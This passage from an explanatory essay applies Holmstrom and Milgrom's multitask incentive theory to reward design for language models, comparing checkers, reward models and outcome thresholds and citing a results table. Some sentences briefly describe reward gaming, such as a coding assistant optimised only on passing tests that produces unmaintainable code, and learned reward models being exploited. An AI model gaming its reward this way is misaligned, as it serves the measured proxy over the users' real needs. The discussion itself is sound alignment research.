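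Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time. A homeowner can easily check the date but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, a fixed wage is best, assuming builders will do some good work without a bonus.

Training a language model involves similar trade-offs. Han and colleagues found that putting more weight on hearts left less room to improve helpfulness and safety. A developer who rewards a coding assistant only for passing tests may get code that nobody can maintain. In the tax example, the outcome measure shows whether returns are correct, but not whether users understand the rule well enough to apply it next year.

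Outcomes that are easy to count should therefore get less weight when they compete with something important that nobody measures. In training, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is weak optimisation pressure, which keeps the unmeasured qualities close to their levels in the starting model.

It is better to measure more of the job where possible. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a check for correctness with a model that learns to distinguish the assistant's answers from human ones. When the assistant fixes code, for example, this rewards the small, readable changes a person would make. *RLBFF* (2025) turns people's written feedback into yes-or-no judgements, such as whether information is accurate or code is readable, and trains a reward model on them.

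### A separate signal for each kind of task

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then offer strong incentives to the first without distracting the second. Developers can do something similar within one model:

reward = checker's score, if a program can check the result

reward = preference model's score, otherwise

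*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes adding firm rules to the preference score for tasks without a checkable answer. The rules include a reward of zero for an answer with invented references and a penalty for unjustified certainty.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several mixtures under controlled conditions. They trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts for each stage of training, using a checker, a reward model or both. The table shows accuracy on maths problems and, for open-ended requests, the win rate against GPT-4 as judged by another AI model.

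| Training | Maths | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 26.5% |
| Maths with a checker | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Half maths with a checker, half chat with a reward model | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Maths with a checker, then chat with a reward model | 83.2% | 80.3% |

Using a checker for the maths half raised accuracy by 2.4 points compared with using the reward model for both halves, and hardly changed the open-ended result. But on another open-ended test, it lowered the win rate from 54.0% to 46.5%. Applying the two signals one after the other gave the best result in both columns, but used twice as much training.

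The model trained only on chat did almost as well at maths as the one trained only on maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning. But an AI judge produced the open-ended scores by comparing answers, so they measure something close to preference and cannot show which mixture would help people most.

A split by task also requires sorting requests, and many requests are mixed. The tax question has a checkable answer, but someone worried about a fine may also need a clear and tactful explanation, which the checker would not reward.

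None of these tests compares how the designs affect real users' outcomes. Meta's test comes closest, but it counted real users' heart reactions instead of measuring their outcomes. The evidence for the surrogate index comes from job training and Netflix, where it predicted the effects of changes but was not used as a reward for a language model. A better test would randomly assign users to versions trained with different designs and measure their outcomes some weeks later.

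### Which signal suits which task

If a program can check the result, the developer should usually start with that check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that such a check is nearly free, gives the same score every time and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The developer can then use satisfaction to help choose among correct answers. There is less reason to rely on the check if it misses something important.

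The best method also depends on how soon the result appears. If a user will know within days whether a repair worked, the developer can ask for a hindsight rating or record the result. If the result takes years, a surrogate index may be the only practical option. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, because a measure that worked in one study may not work in the next.

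When the stakes are high, requiring a minimum outcome score is better than using a weighted sum. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 for satisfaction and 0 for outcome gets the same reward as one that scores 0.5 on both. That may be acceptable for a film recommendation but not for a medicine dose, where no amount of satisfaction makes up for a dangerous error. The minimum should apply to each answer, because a good average can still include a few disastrous answers. For low-stakes requests, the mistakes prevented by measuring outcomes may be too minor to justify the effort.

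The developer also has to know whose goal the outcome represents. Usually it should be the user's own, whether she wants to enjoy a story or pass an exam. But an employer or school may set the goal instead, and can reasonably ask for accurate work or real learning. The developer should still collect users' ratings separately then, because they may reveal drawbacks that the institution's measure leaves out.
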